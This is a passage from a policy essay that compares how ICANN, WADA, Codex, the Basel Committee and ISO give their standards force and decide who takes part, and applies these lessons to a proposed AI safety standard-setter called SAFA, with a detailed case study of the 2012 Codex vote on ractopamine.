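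The contract expired on 1 October 2016. According to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016), the agency released Verisign from its duty to get government approval for changes on 20 October, and a direct contract between ICANN and Verisign took effect four days later. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, now performs the IANA functions. According to Verisign, it and ICANN renewed their contract for another eight years in October 2024.

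In exchange for this independence, ICANN gave its community new powers to reject budgets and bylaw changes and to remove directors. The community can also stop the board from moving ICANN's main office out of California, so the organisation remains within reach of American courts. The US government is still one of the governments that advise ICANN.

One reason Strickling gave for giving up the contract was that other governments had cited American stewardship as grounds for handing the domain name system to the United Nations. An AI standard-setter supervised by the SEC or another US agency could face the same difficulty, because supervision by one powerful government may reassure that country's citizens but make people elsewhere more suspicious.

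### How a private anti-doping code reached national law

WADA's main standard is the World Anti-Doping Code, which defines doping and sets out how to test for and punish it. It took effect in 2004, and a new edition applies from 1 January 2027 (World Anti-Doping Agency, *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, 2026). The Code binds only the organisations that have accepted it, which include Olympic committees, international sports federations and national anti-doping agencies.

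The federations write the Code into their own rules and require their national associations to apply it. Athletes accept those rules when they join a club or enter a competition. A swimmer who wants to race at her national championships cannot opt out of the doping rules, so her consent is rather like the baker's consent to ICANN's dispute policy.

The federations have a reason to sign the Code, since a federation that refuses risks its sport's place in the Olympics. WADA also checks whether signatories do what they promised. The OECD's *World Anti-Doping Code Compliance Program* reports that WADA had identified over 10,000 corrective actions since 2017. If a signatory does not make the corrections, WADA can declare it non-compliant and impose sanctions, which the signatory can dispute at the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

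This pressure works less well on sports that don't depend on the Olympics. The major North American professional leagues, such as the National Football League, have never signed the Code. They run their own drug-testing programmes and earn their money from their own competitions.

WADA also needed governments, because a sports federation cannot search a laboratory or seize steroids at a border. *2005 UNESCO Konvention gegen Doping im Sport* explains that many governments cannot be bound by a private document. Governments therefore began with a political statement, the Copenhagen Declaration. By the time a treaty was open for ratification, 181 countries had signed the declaration and more than 570 sports organisations had adopted the Code, according to a WADA announcement carried by Sportcal.

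The treaty was the International Convention against Doping in Sport. The members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted it unanimously in October 2005, and it entered into force on 1 February 2007. More than 170 states have since joined, according to *International Convention against Doping in Sport*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE. Some countries have also put the treaty into national legislation. Botswana's anti-doping law, as published by Botswana Laws, includes the convention as a schedule.

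UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping In Sport* (2005) gives WADA's two main texts different legal force. The Prohibited List, which names banned substances and methods, is in an annex, so it is part of the treaty and binds the states that join. The Code is in an appendix, which is there for information. States promise to respect the Code's principles but do not turn all of it into international law.

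When WADA changes the Prohibited List, the treaty's annex changes too unless two-thirds of the states in the treaty object in time. A government can also refuse a change for itself. A private foundation can therefore alter a binding international text without a new vote in any parliament. This makes sense for a list of drugs that chemists are always trying to get around, but it means governments must notice a bad change and act quickly.

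### Codex and the presumption in trade law

Codex standards gained much of their force from a trade treaty, the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which took effect in 1995. The agreement covers national rules on food safety and on animal and plant health that may affect trade, and it names Codex as the source of international standards for food safety.

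Article 3 of the agreement requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist, but allows exceptions. If a national measure conforms to the standard, the agreement deems it necessary to protect health and presumes that it complies with trade law. A government may choose a higher level of protection if it has a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment that supports the measure.

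Suppose Codex allows 0.1 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of mangoes. An importing country that adopts this limit has a strong defence if an exporting country complains at the WTO. A country that allows only 0.01 milligrams may have to produce evidence that its stricter limit is based on a risk assessment. The exporting country still has to prove its case, and the importing country can still win.

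The pressure is mostly on countries that want to be stricter, because foreign exporters have little reason to complain if a country lets its own farmers use more of the pesticide than Codex recommends. A standard that governments adopted to protect consumers can therefore discourage a country from protecting them more. An AI safety standard with the same legal status could likewise discourage a country from requiring tougher tests than SAFA's.

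Only governments can bring these disputes, so a grower has to persuade her own government to take up her complaint, and it may prefer not to upset an important trading partner. The agreement also isn't much help to a grower whose beans fail a supermarket's private standard, because its duties fall on governments and it is disputed how far they cover private retailers' conduct.

Some countries also follow international standards because they cannot afford to write their own. Delimatsis and colleagues report that African states follow International Telecommunication Union standards for this reason. The same is probably true of food standards, because setting a pesticide limit from scratch requires toxicologists and field trials.

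### Basel and the supervisors who go home

The Basel Committee's best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding (mainly shareholders' money) that can absorb losses. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $100 million of loans weighted at 100% needed at least $8 million.

Banks have no legal duty to obey the Basel Committee itself. The supervisors who agree on a standard put it into national rules, through regulations from the banking agencies in the United States and through legislation in the European Union. This step gives legislators, courts and banks another chance to change or delay the standard. The committee reviews how closely its members' rules match the agreed standard, but it cannot rewrite those rules.

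Markets also add some pressure, because investors and credit-rating agencies compare banks' capital, and a bank that falls below the Basel minimum may have to pay more to borrow. Supervisors can also refuse to let a foreign bank open branches if they think its home country supervises it badly. A country outside the committee may therefore adopt a standard it had no part in writing so that its banks can do business abroad.

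The private standards for company accounts followed a similar path. Accountants' associations from nine countries founded what is now the International Accounting Standards Board in 1973, and its standards were voluntary at first. Some stock exchanges later began to accept accounts that used them. But Botzem and Hofmann conclude that the decisive step was agreement with public authorities, which made the standards binding. They add that governments then had less discretion than when they set their own accounting rules.

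These routes differ in who can resist a standard and where. A registry can fight ICANN in arbitration, while a federation that rejects the Code risks losing its place in the Olympics. A government that wants a stricter limit than Codex's can defend it at the WTO. Banks that lose an argument in Basel can try again at home, where they know the legislators. A route with many later stages gives both the public and powerful firms more chances to object, but the firms are better able to follow a standard from one stage to the next.

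### Possible routes for an AI standard

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) proposes three layers of AI governance: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. The second and third layers would build on standards and specifications from the first, similar to what happened in accounting. This would give companies like Microsoft a large influence over the content of later laws, which is a reason to look closely at how an industry standard might become binding.

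**Statute** is the most direct route. A legislature could order developers to meet a named standard, or it could presume that those who meet the standard comply with the law, as Article 3 of the SPS Agreement does and as the EU already does with technical standards. If the law names one dated edition, it would soon be out of date under Hassabis's plan to revise the tests every three months. If it names whatever edition is current, SAFA would gain a power like WADA's over the Prohibited List. An objection period could be a compromise if a public agency had the staff to examine each revision. Developers could resist a statute in the legislature and in court, as could other people who were organised enough or had legal standing.

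**Contract** would be easier to start. SAFA's members could promise one another to follow its standards and accept expulsion or a financial penalty if they did not. To reach other developers, SAFA would need control over something they depend on, as ICANN has with the root zone. The nearest equivalent is computing power, since cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer that had not passed the tests. But there are many data centres and only one root zone file, and some developers own the data centres they use. Google sells cloud services and develops its own models, so it would be deciding whether to supply its competitors. Members of the public, like the baker, would probably have no contract on which to sue.

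**Procurement** means that a government or another large customer buys only from developers that meet the standard. A health ministry could do this without a new AI law by putting the requirement in its tender. A developer can resist by giving up the sale, which is easy if the customer is small and hard if it is a defence ministry. The weakness is that the customer may care mainly about its own risks. A hospital would want to know whether a model gives doctors safe advice, but might not ask whether it could help somebody attack a power grid.

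**Insurance** would work more like the market pressure on banks. An insurer could charge a developer more, or refuse cover, if it had not passed SAFA's tests. This would have much effect only if the developer faced a serious chance of having to pay for harm it caused and wanted insurance against it. The largest companies might prefer to bear the risk themselves. Insurers also price cover from past losses, and they have little experience of the rare AI disasters that worry people most. A developer that thought the tests unfair could look for another insurer, but the people its AI might harm would have no say in the terms.

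Hassabis eventually wants the United States to make meeting the standards a condition of **market access**, which resembles Olympic eligibility. Other governments might respond with their own tests or complain that the condition was a disguised trade barrier. It would also be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, since a user can get a copy from abroad even if the developer never sells the model in the country.

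An AI standard may well gain force first through contracts, procurement and insurance, because all three could start before a legislature agrees on anything. These routes also give outsiders the fewest opportunities to object. If lawmakers acted later, developers, auditors and insurers might already have built their work around SAFA's tests, and requiring different ones could be expensive.

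## Who takes part and who decides

If contracts and procurement can establish a standard before any legislature considers it, the people present when SAFA first writes its tests will have a lot of influence. But "taking part" can mean having the right to attend a meeting and speak, to comment on a draft in writing, to vote, or to block a decision that others support. A body can let many people speak and comment while allowing only a small group to vote or block decisions.

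| Body | Attend | Comment | Vote | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Anyone, at its public meetings | Anyone | Sixteen directors, after recognised groups have voted on policies | Five community groups can stop some board decisions if enough of them agree |
| WADA | Board members and invited observers | Sports bodies, governments, athletes and others, when WADA revises the Code | Sport and governments in equal numbers, plus a few independent members | Neither sport nor governments can win a vote alone |
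| Codex | Governments and approved observers | Governments and approved observers | Governments, one vote each | Nobody has a veto, but a determined group of governments can delay a standard |
| Basel | Members and a few observers | Anyone, when the committee publishes a draft | Nobody votes formally, because members decide by consensus | In principle, any member that refuses to agree |

### Companies, users and governments at ICANN

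ICANN is the easiest of the four for an outsider to approach, but its decisions depend on recognised groups. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for generic domain endings such as .com, and its council has two houses. One house is made up of registries and registrars, which have contracts with ICANN. The other is shared by commercial users, such as trademark owners, and non-commercial users, such as civil liberties groups. A policy needs support in both houses, so the contracted companies cannot pass one alone.

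The policy then goes to ICANN's board. Under the 2022 edition of ICANN's bylaws, a nominating committee chooses eight of the sixteen voting directors. The GNSO, the organisation for internet addresses and the organisation for country domain endings each choose two. The At-Large community, which speaks for ordinary internet users, chooses one, and ICANN's president holds the remaining seat. Directors must act in ICANN's interests rather than represent the group that chose them. They may not vote on a matter in which they have a direct and material financial interest.

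Government officials cannot be directors. Instead, governments sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which sends a liaison to the board who may speak but not vote. The board does not have to follow the committee's advice, but if no government formally objects to the advice, it counts as "consensus advice" and the board can reject it only by a 60% vote. The board and the committee must then try in good faith to find a solution they can both accept.

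The reformers who wrote the rule in 2016 wanted to restrict governments' influence while still hearing their advice. According to ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the recommendation was meant only to limit the cases in which the board had to seek a mutually acceptable solution. It created no new duty to carry out governments' advice.

With all sixteen directors present, the 60% threshold requires ten votes, only one more than an ordinary majority. In 2011, before the threshold existed, the board approved .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, against governments' advice by nine votes to three, with four abstentions. The same vote would fail today if the abstaining directors counted as present. A policy that the GNSO council has passed by a supermajority has more protection than governments' advice, because the board needs more than two-thirds, or eleven votes, to reject it.

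The procedure around the vote is probably a greater burden on the board than the need for one extra director's vote. btw.media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* lists some of the problems, including delay, repeated explanations, diplomatic friction and the risk that governments will pass their own laws. These problems may lead the board to drop a proposal before any vote, which makes the rule's effect hard to measure.

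For example, when several applicants want the same new domain ending and cannot agree on who gets it, ICANN can sell it to the highest bidder. In June 2023 governments advised ICANN to avoid such auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, in which a charity would have to outbid a company, and suggested drawing lots as a possible alternative.

A year later the board said it might not follow this advice, because the two kinds of applicant were hard to tell apart, a lottery could be illegal, and existing policy allowed auctions. The governments' committee then asked for a wider discussion before the board decided, according to GAC's *Auctions* (2024). The two sides agreed that applicants could name a replacement ending in case someone else wanted their first choice. In January 2025, about nineteen months after the original advice, the board formally rejected it and adopted this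 compromise. Governments had changed the outcome but had not ended the auctions.

### The Empowered Community

The 2016 reform also created the Empowered Community, the legal association through which ICANN's community can overrule its board. Its five participants are the GNSO, the organisations for internet addresses and for country domain endings, the governments' committee, and the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents users.

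The community has considerable powers on paper. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and bylaw changes, and changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. It can remove directors, including all of them except the president at once, and it can go to court to enforce its rights. Before taking a seat, directors must sign a letter of resignation that takes effect if the community removes them.

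Using these powers is harder. btw.media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* describes the process for rejecting a board decision. A member of the public has 21 days to persuade one of the five participants to accept a petition. That participant then has seven days to find a second participant to support it. If it does, ICANN holds a public forum before the participants decide. Most rejections need four of the five in favour and no more than one against, while rejecting an ordinary bylaw change usually needs three in favour.

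The threshold for removing a director depends on who chose the director. A group can remove a director it nominated by a three-quarters majority. Removing the whole board requires the support of four of the five participants. To prevent governments from acting twice, their committee cannot vote on a challenge to a board decision that carried out the committee's consensus advice.

The community has used its power to approve changes. It held its first public forum in June 2017, on a plan to move complaints about ICANN's decisions to a new board committee, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017). It also approved bylaw changes in 2023 and July 2026. The changes could not have taken effect without its consent, but the board had proposed them. btw.media describes no case in which the community rejected a budget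 or removed a director.

It has come closest to a confrontation over ICANN's accountability reviews. The bylaws require regular reviews of matters such as accountability and security, but the board had let several fall behind schedule. In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change that would pause the reviews for up to two years while the community redesigned the system. ALAC objected, calculating in its *Empowered Community Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one.

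ALAC filed its petition on 1 June and had until 8 June to find a supporter. Wheeler (2026) told the community's representatives in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* that the petition had lapsed without a public forum because none of the other four participants supported it. Nobody had petitioned against that year's budgets.

Not all of the other participants thought the board was right. Several groups within the GNSO shared some of ALAC's concerns, but not strongly enough to back the petition (Chew, 2026, *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*). The address organisation consulted its regional communities and received no support for the petition (NRO, 2026, *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*). A similar petition had failed in 2025. ALAC complained that the other participants had dismissed that one without explanation, but btw.media reports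 that the country-domain organisation did publish its reasons. The country-domain organisation was also worried about the delays but wanted to rethink the reviews before starting another.

Both petitions failed at the earlier step, where one group has to find an ally within a few days or weeks, so the high final thresholds played no direct part. This step stops a single faction from tying up the organisation, but it also meant that ALAC lost before it could make its case at a forum where others might have changed their minds. btw.media suggests holding a hearing, without a vote, before the search for a second supporter ends. Such a hearing would have taken little effort in 2026.

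The threat of removal or rejection may still make directors more careful, since they know that others can challenge a budget during a waiting period before it takes effect. But the users' representatives have twice tried and failed to restart the reviews that are supposed to check on ICANN.

### Countries and companies at Codex

Each member country has one vote at Codex, but Codex seldom votes. Its chairs look for consensus, and the Commission decides by majority vote if that fails, as it did in 2012 over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Consensus can protect a small country from being outvoted, but it works best for countries that can send someone to every committee and keep objecting. A country that misses the drafting may find that the others have already agreed.

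More than 200 organisations, including industry associations and consumer groups, have observer status, which lets them speak and submit papers but not vote. Companies can also take part through government delegations, because each government chooses its own delegation and may include people from industry. A food company's chemist could advise her government's delegates during the meeting, while a consumer group sat with the observers.

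*Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993) has the best-known count of participants at Codex meetings. It found that about a quarter of those listed between 1989 and 1991 came from industry and only about 1% from public-interest groups. The count doesn't show who changed a standard, and some of the industry's experts may have said little. It is also more than thirty years old and predates the trade agreement that gave Codex standards much of their legal force. That agreement gave companies a stronger reason to attend, so they probably haven't lost interest since.

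FAO and WHO launched the Codex Trust Fund in 2003 to help poorer countries take part. Until 2015 it mainly paid for officials to travel to meetings. Evaluations of this first phase found that it widened attendance but did less to improve what countries could contribute. An official who arrives without data on her own country's food, or a position agreed with her ministry, can add little to a debate about pesticide residues. The second phase, which began in 2016, therefore moved most of the money to multi-year projects that strengthen food-standards work within countries.

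### Late arrivals at Basel and WADA

The Basel Committee had 13 member countries at the start of 2009, nearly all of them rich and most of them European. The financial crisis made this hard to defend, because the banks that had failed were mostly in countries that wrote the rules, while China, India and Brazil had no seat. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, called for wider membership, and the committee admitted seven countries in March. In June it added the remaining G20 countries, along with Singapore and Hong Kong, which brought the total to 27 jurisdictions.

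Most countries are still not members of the committee, and South Africa is the only African member. A few other countries are observers, and any supervisor or bank can comment on a published draft, but a supervisor in Kenya or Vietnam cannot hold up a decision as a member can. The new members also joined late. The committee published Basel III, its main response to the crisis, in December 2010, eighteen months after the second group joined, and it built on two earlier accords that the new members had no part in writing.

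Neither sports bodies nor governments trusted the other to run anti-doping alone, so WADA's founders split the seats on its Foundation Board equally between them. The split stops either side from outvoting the other, but it treats doping as a matter between organisations. Athletes, who have to give urine samples and can lose their careers, were not a party to the agreement.

Athletes had some representation. Some of the sport movement's seats went to members of the International Olympic Committee's own athletes' commission, and WADA had an advisory athletes' committee. Recent reforms replaced that committee with an Athlete Council and gave the council a few seats of its own on WADA's governing bodies. This is an improvement, but athletes can still easily be outvoted, and some council members come from athletes' commissions within organised sport. Athletes' unions that are independent of the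 federations have no seats of their own.

Botzem and Hofmann argue that standard-setters control access to their decisions partly to protect the experts' position and partly to win acceptance from people outside the profession. On this view, a body opens up when it needs somebody's cooperation. That fits Basel, where the old members wanted large emerging economies to follow the rules. It would also mean that groups whose cooperation a body doesn't need will wait longest for access.

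### What a seat is worth

ISO has the longest record of trying to give poorer countries a real part in private standard-setting. Like Codex, it gives each country one vote. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes how newly independent countries joined in the 1950s and 1960s and wanted standards that met their own needs. ISO created a committee on developing countries in 1961 and later added cheaper kinds of membership, training and travel grants. In 2003 it introduced "twinning", which lets a richer and a poorer country lead a technical committee together. Since 2006 it has had five-year plans for developing countries.

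That account relies partly on interviews with eleven current or former ISO officials, who may be inclined to judge the efforts kindly. The cheaper memberships are useful because they let countries follow the work without paying in full, but following the work is not the same as helping to write the standards.

Recent work on AI standards suggests that the problem remains. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts about standards for advanced AI, using fairness in large language models as a case study. They deliberately chose people with different positions, including standards writers in the traditional organisations, members of competing industry groups, and users of standards in companies and governments. Such interviews are useful for learning how the process works, since little of it is public. They cannot be used to estimate how common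 each opinion is, because the interviewees were not a random sample.

The formal membership of ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI looked fairly broad, with 45 participating countries and 25 observers. One interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had worked in. But interviewees said that civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies, and people from the Global South were underrepresented. Richer countries sent much larger delegations and spoke more. Delegates from the Global South often abstained from votes because they had been less involved in the work.

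Time was a large part of the burden of taking part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer would need more than eighteen months to feel comfortable in the process. Another compared people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in". The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but the difference is believable. A volunteer who misses a few meetings may not know which parts of a draft can still be changed.

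Some interviewees also said that large companies place experts on several countries' national committees. A company whose employees help form the positions of five committees may influence five votes. The one-country-one-vote rule stops a large country from getting extra votes, but it does much less to limit the influence of a company that operates in many countries.

Roberts and Ziosi note that there is very little public data on who proposes standards or helps to draft them, so the evidence that attendance brings influence comes mostly from participants' own accounts. Participants may blame the process when they lose an argument and think the best argument won when they win. Counting how often each group's proposals end up in a finished standard would help. Companies pay full-time staff to attend, which is some evidence that they expect a return.

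Interviewees said that OpenAI and some other developers were largely absent from the formal standards organisations. These developers had no tradition of taking part, and their products, unlike internet equipment, could work without a shared standard. They preferred faster-moving groups that write similar documents. SAFA would be one such group, and the developers would also write its membership rules.

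Wider participation can also delay agreement. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that people who could attend only now and then sometimes reopened questions on which a committee had nearly agreed. The US standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have tried an easier route, inviting a wider group to comment on drafts and passing the comments to the committees. Some civil society participants doubted that anything short of full participation would give them real influence. Their view fits the experience of ALAC, whose comments on the bylaw change led to few changes in the text before ALAC filed its petition. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and people from the Global South. These grants might also reduce delays, since people who can afford to attend every meeting have less need to reopen earlier questions.

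### Who would be missing from SAFA

The published accounts of SAFA do not explain who would have a vote besides its three founders, or whether it will keep the seats that Hassabis proposed for outsiders.

**Rival developers** are the easiest group to include because they have money, expertise and a strong reason to attend, but they do not all want the same thing. A rule on open models could affect Meta, Moonshot and a university group that releases small models, and one "open-source representative" could hardly speak for all three. If rivals join only after the founders have set the first benchmarks, they will be in the same position as the Basel Committee's new members in 2009. Including them would make it harder for the founders to write rules that suit only themselves, although a board full of AI companies could still agree to keep the tests easy.

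**Other countries** could have an advisory committee like ICANN's. But protecting the committee's advice only when no government objects would probably do little for AI, since the United States or China could remove the protection by objecting. A voting rule would avoid this, but SAFA's founders might not accept being outvoted by governments. For a country without a frontier developer, the cost of sending qualified people could matter as much as the voting rule, because an official who has never run a dangerous-capability test would have trouble judging whether SAFA's tests were any good.

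**Workers** hardly appear in these plans. Employees of the laboratories see test results and internal warnings that a board member may never see, and the report about dismissed warnings at OpenAI suggests why their knowledge matters. In some ways they resemble WADA's athletes, since they live with the rules every day while their employers negotiate them. A worker chosen by her employer would be a weak representative, because the employer could also dismiss her. People outside the laboratories whose jobs AI may change also have an interest, but a body testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons may not be the right place to pursue it.

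**The exposed public** is the hardest group to include. Somebody whose hospital loses power after an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or had any particular reason to follow SAFA's work before the attack. Consumer or safety organisations could speak for such people, but they would need paid staff. If SAFA revised its tests every three months, as Hassabis wants, and newcomers took eighteen months to learn the process, they would miss about six revisions before they could contribute with confidence.

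Secrecy would make this harder still, because SAFA cannot publish a test for comment and also keep it secret. Hassabis has a good reason for hiding the tests from developers. Outsiders could still comment on which dangers the tests cover and how much risk a model may pose before it fails. Those questions require less technical knowledge than the tests themselves, and the public has at least as strong a claim as the laboratories to help answer them.

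## Whether published reasons change decisions

Someone with no vote at SAFA could still influence its tests if SAFA had to publish its reasons and answer objections. Under such a duty, a body announces that it is considering a rule, publishes a draft with the evidence behind it, and invites comments. It then replies to the comments and explains its decision.

Suppose SAFA proposed to pass any model that solves fewer than a fifth of a set of hacking tasks. A hospital might comment that its old computers are easier to break into than the ones in the test. If SAFA has to reply, it must either show that the test covers such computers or admit that it has left hospitals out. Otherwise, it can ignore the comment. The hospital also needs to see the evidence, because without it the hospital cannot know which computers the testers used.

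### Consultation at ICANN, Basel and WADA

ICANN must explain its final decisions more fully than the other three bodies. Its bylaws require at least 21 days' notice before the board acts on a policy that substantially affects the internet or outsiders. ICANN must let people comment and reply to one another's comments. After acting, the board publishes its reasons, including any effects on security and finances, and how each director voted.

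But a body can reply to objections without changing its decision. In 2019 ICANN proposed removing the limit on price rises for .org domain names, which many charities use. It received more than 3,000 comments, nearly all against the change. ICANN's staff summarised the objections and answered that most other domain endings had no such limit, and that owners could renew for up to ten years before a price rise took effect. ICANN then signed the contract without the limit. The number of comments did not bind ICANN, and many came from an organised campaign. But the answer did little to help a charity that could not easily give up a name it had used for twenty years.

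The Basel Committee normally gives people about 90 days to comment on a draft and puts the comments online. It also runs impact studies, in which banks calculate how much capital they would need under the proposed rules. These studies can expose a formula that gives absurd results before it becomes a standard. But the banks supply the figures and the committee publishes only combined results, so an outsider cannot check whether a particular bank exaggerated.

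The Basel Committee sometimes changes its drafts before adopting them. In June 2022 it proposed a fixed extra charge of 2.5% on the safer kinds of crypto-assets that banks hold, to cover weaknesses in the underlying technology. The final standard, published that December, instead let supervisors impose a charge if they saw a weakness. Both texts are public, but comparing them does not show which comment, if any, persuaded the committee.

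WADA revises its Code in stages. For the 2027 edition, it first asked sports bodies, governments and athletes for ideas, then circulated successive drafts before its board approved the final text in Busan, South Korea, in December 2025. Holding several rounds of consultation rather than one lets people object to wording that first appears in the second draft.

WADA can ban a substance that meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may endanger athletes' health, or its use may violate the "spirit of sport". An athlete accused of doping cannot challenge WADA's judgement on these points. In 2022 WADA kept its ban on cannabis during competitions partly because its experts thought that using the drug violated the spirit of sport. WADA openly stated that the ban rested partly on this value judgement, though many athletes would disagree with it.

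### Eight steps at Codex

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* divides writing a food standard into eight steps. The Commission decides to begin (Step 1). The secretariat arranges a first draft (Step 2) and sends it to governments and interested international organisations for comment (Step 3). A specialist committee considers the comments and may amend the text (Step 4). The Commission can then adopt it as a draft standard (Step 5). After a second round of comments and committee work (Steps 6 and 7), the Commission decides whether to adopt the final standard (Step 8).

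The process should normally take no more than five years. The Commission can skip the second round by a two-thirds vote if the committee recommends it. It can also hold a draft at Step 8 almost indefinitely. Limits for a hormone that makes cows produce more milk had been there since 1995, and were still there when the Commission discussed them again in 2012.

Codex offers a generous two rounds of comments, but its duty to reply is weak. The committee can consider comments at Steps 4 and 7, but it does not have to answer each one. The Commission's report on each session records its conclusions and, if members ask, a statement of minority views. Someone who wants to know why Codex chose a particular limit may have to piece together the answer from several meeting reports and a scientific evaluation.

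### Scientists assess the risk and governments decide

Under Codex's working principles, joint expert bodies of FAO and WHO are mainly responsible for risk assessment, while the Codex Alimentarius Commission and its committees handle risk management. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives and veterinary drugs. It estimates how much of a substance a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, and recommends limits for residues in food. The governments then decide whether to adopt those limits.

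The split protects the science from governments that want a more convenient answer. It should also stop scientists from deciding how much risk other people should accept, which is not a scientific question. But governments need a rule for which non-scientific arguments they may use, and they have argued about it for decades.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* require standards to rest on "sound scientific analysis and evidence". Where appropriate, Codex also considers "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. These factors must not affect the scientific basis of the analysis or create unjustified trade barriers. Anyone who raises an economic concern should support it with figures, and Codex should record which factors it used and why.

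The strictest condition is that Codex should consider only factors that countries can accept worldwide, or across a region for a regional standard. This excludes many of the reasons people have for objecting to a food. If most Europeans dislike meat from animals treated with growth drugs and most Brazilians don't mind it, the Europeans' dislike does not count, however strong it is. When members agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ about other considerations, a member may instead abstain from accepting a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

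A good defence of the rule is that if any national preference counted, a government could block imports to protect its farmers and say that its consumers were uneasy. Poorer exporting countries would probably suffer most, because they have less power to retaliate. But this defence works only if the scientific part is free of contested values. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) argued that value judgements are part of risk assessment too, and the case of ractopamine supports that argument.

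### Deriving a safe dose of ractopamine

Ractopamine, the growth drug on which Codex voted in 2012, speeds up the heart at high enough doses. JECFA based its daily limit on a study of six healthy volunteers, from which it judged that a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart.

JECFA then divided this dose by 50, using a factor of 10 for differences between people and a further factor of 5 for sensitive individuals and the small size of the study (FAO, 2010). The result was 1.34 micrograms per kilogram, which JECFA rounded down to 1. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore consume up to 60 micrograms a day.

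JECFA used this to recommend residue limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney. It checked the limits by estimating the intake of someone whose meat always contained the maximum residue. Including the drug's breakdown products, the total was about 50 micrograms a day, or 84% of the allowance. A later estimate based on typical residues was only 9 micrograms.

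These steps are careful, but another competent scientist might make some of the choices differently. If JECFA had used 10 instead of 5 for the second factor, the daily allowance for a 60-kilogram person would have been about 40 micrograms. That is below the theoretical maximum of 50, so JECFA would have had to defend or lower its residue limits.

Animal studies could have led to a much lower limit. JECFA's toxicology review (on IPCS INCHEM) describes eight beagles given doses of 0, 2, 50 and 125 micrograms per kilogram. Their hearts sped up at 50 and 125 but not at 2. Monkeys showed no effect on the heart at 125. Dividing the dogs' no-effect dose by 100, the usual factor for animal studies, would have given a daily limit of 0.02 micrograms per kilogram, one-fiftieth of JECFA's.

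JECFA had good reasons to prefer evidence from people. The dog experiment also left a wide gap between 2 and 50, so the real threshold may have been well above 2. But results from six healthy volunteers reveal little about someone with a weak heart, and the review acknowledged that applying them to patients with chronic heart failure would be complicated.

The European Commission asked the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, to examine JECFA's assessment. In 2009 EFSA's experts agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer, but concluded that the human study could not support any daily limit. The scientific dispute was therefore mainly about a small amount of data on the heart, which JECFA had considered good enough with a large safety factor.

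American regulators reached a third position. Their daily intake limit is 1.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, close to JECFA's, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ractopamine* (2019) allows 50 micrograms per kilogram in pig muscle, five times the Codex limit. The United States was campaigning for an international standard stricter than its own because its exporters would be better off under a strict standard than under a ban.

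### China's objection and the experts' reply

China complained more specifically that JECFA had recommended no limits for lungs, stomachs and intestines, which many people in China eat. Chinese officials were also concerned about local pig breeds and farming methods. In 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to examine new Chinese data on residues.

Laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had fed pigs ractopamine for 30 days and measured what remained after the feeding stopped. In the Wuhan study, the lungs contained more of the drug than the liver or kidneys, and researchers could still detect it nine days later. FAO and WHO had no time or money for a regular meeting, so JECFA held an electronic one between January and May 2010. The report lists five expert members, four based in countries then in the EU and one in the United States.

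JECFA accepted that lungs might need a separate limit, but found no reason to change the four limits it had already recommended, according to a paper published by the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents American interests there. This part of the process worked much as it should, because China presented evidence and independent experts examined it and published an answer that others could check. China continued to object, but might have found the answer more convincing if the five experts had included someone who knew Chinese diets and farms well.

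### Sixty-nine votes to sixty-seven

The draft limits had reached Step 8, but members could not agree to adopt them. When the 2011 session failed to adopt them, the US trade representative's office complained that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority. The deadlock was unusual because Codex adopts dozens of standards by consensus every year (Alemanno and Capodieci, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, 2012).

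In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members agreed by 92 to 41 to vote in secret, by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and by 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that seven countries abstained in the final vote. If one country had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

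The secret ballot is hard to reconcile with a duty to give reasons. Even after years of scientific papers, no government had to reveal how it voted or why. Secrecy may have protected small countries from pressure by large trading partners, but it also meant that citizens could not ask their ministers to explain their country's vote.

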